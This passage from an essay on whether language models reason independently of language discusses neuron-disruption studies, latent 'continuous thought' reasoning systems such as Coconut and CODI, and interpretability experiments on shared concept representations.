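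score = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

The effect is how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the other one changes as the neuron's activity changes. A neuron therefore scores high only if its activity differs between the two problems and the model's answer depends on that activity.

The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different areas shared 3.0%. They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the activity those neurons had on the alternative problem, and measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks.

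| Area of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that area | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the models' language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left their reasoning mostly intact. When their physical-reasoning neurons were disrupted instead, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This looks a lot like the contrast between S.A., who could still find rules after losing his grammar, and people who speak fluently but can no longer solve problems.

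GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else. That fits the suggestion by Mahowald and colleagues that functional competence goes with separate mechanisms. But GPT-2 is far smaller than the other models and had much less training, so the comparison can't show that separation makes a model reason well.

The results may exaggerate how little reasoning depends on language. Most of the eight language tasks tested grammatical agreement, such as choosing between "this man" and "these men", so the language neurons may be specialised for little more than agreement. The scoring method also ignores anything a model does in the same way for both problems in a pair. To solve either version of a word problem, a model has to work out how the sentences fit together, and neurons that do this equally for both will get a low score. The comparison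 between hard and easy syllogisms in the brain scans had the same weakness. The models could evidently still read the problems after losing their language neurons, so much of what they use to understand sentences must lie elsewhere.

Another objection is that language and reasoning can use different mechanisms in an adult without having developed separately, as *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out. This applies even more clearly to a text-only model, which learned everything from language. Separable parts in a trained model are good evidence that no single system for building sentences does all its reasoning, but they are no evidence that it learned to reason without language.

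### Reasoning without writing it down

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps were the vehicle of the models' reasoning, in Carruthers's sense, the models should be unable to do that reasoning without the words.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe Coconut, a system in which a language model reasons without putting each step into words. The model feeds the activity in its last layer, which they call a "continuous thought", directly into the next step instead of first turning it into a word. On some logic problems that require a lot of searching, Coconut did better than a model that wrote out its steps.

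Their explanation is that writing out a step commits the model to one way forward, which may turn out several steps later to be a bad choice. A continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them together before ruling any out. Putting each step into words therefore seems to hinder reasoning on problems of this kind.

Coconut doesn't show that a model could learn to reason without language, because it began as an ordinary language model. A later system, CODI, depends on written reasoning even more directly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how one version of the model writes out its steps, while another learns to give the right answer and match its internal states to those of the first at certain points. The second version reasons without words but learned how from one that used them, much as some children learn arithmetic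 on an abacus and later calculate by imagining one. Published tests of both systems have used fairly small models, such as GPT-2 and versions of Llama and Qwen with one and four billion parameters.

Ordinary models can also work through several steps without writing them down. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 became active first, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49. Writing still helps, though. After the team removed the most active word directions, the model did much worse on mathematical problems if it had to answer at once, but its performance fell far less if it could write out its steps. The researchers suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

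This is close to Clark's view of language as a tool. The written steps help a model with long problems, and may be necessary when it can't hold all the intermediate results internally. But the model produces each step through processing that is not itself writing, and it can learn to do some of the same reasoning without writing the steps down.

### Are shared concepts just shared statistics?

A sceptic can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that models have concepts. In any language, the word for "book" tends to occur near the words for "read", "page" and "library". A network that only summarised which words occur together would therefore represent "book" and "livre" similarly, especially if its training texts included translations. The shared representations would then be evidence that texts in different languages resemble one another, but would not show whether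 the model understands what a book is.

In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) argue that standard language models rely mainly on which words occur together, and so fail to form a consistent picture of the people and events in a text. They cite as evidence the difficulty models have inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

Their remedy is a model that compresses each sentence into a single internal state, which they call a "thought", and uses these states instead of the words of earlier sentences. It improved faster than a comparable version of GPT-2 at reversing statements about fathers and sons, and GPT-2 would have needed about 5–8% more text to predict words equally well. These gains are modest, and the models had at most about 85 million parameters. The results suggest that a model can benefit from a level of representation above the word, but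 they are not evidence that larger models have failed to develop one.

The best reply to the sceptic is that a model can use one shared representation to answer different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to the right ones for China. A statistical summary of the word "France" might explain why "Paris" often follows it, but this result involves more than that one association. It is roughly what Evans's generality constraint requires, since the model could use the same representation in different thoughts. Even if the sceptic calls the representation a statistic, it does much of what a concept does. It also matters little that the model learned it from regularities in texts, since texts in different languages share these regularities largely because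 their writers live in the same world.

The reply is only partly successful, because the exchanges often failed. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words. The researchers think many exchanges failed because the model's own representation of a concept didn't match the direction for any single word. If so, the failures reflect the limits of the method more than those of the model, but they still aren't evidence for general concepts.

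Han and colleagues considered a version of the same objection. Problems about physics mention materials and objects, and problems about people mention feelings, so the neurons might divide by vocabulary rather than by type of reasoning. They reply that GPT-2 also represents the meanings of such words but has no separate groups of neurons for physical, social and formal reasoning. When they controlled for how similar the problems were in meaning, the overlap between neurons still carried information about the type of reasoning.

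Nearly all of this evidence concerns concepts that have names, such as "book", "spider" or "France". An animal that recognises a particular person by smell has a way of thinking about her that no word expresses, and people can often tell two faces or two wines apart without being able to say how. If a text-only model has a conceptual faculty that is more than a by-product of its vocabulary, it should also reason with some concepts it has no word for. Dumas's and Gurnee's teams used methods that start from words, so those methods are badly suited to finding such concepts.
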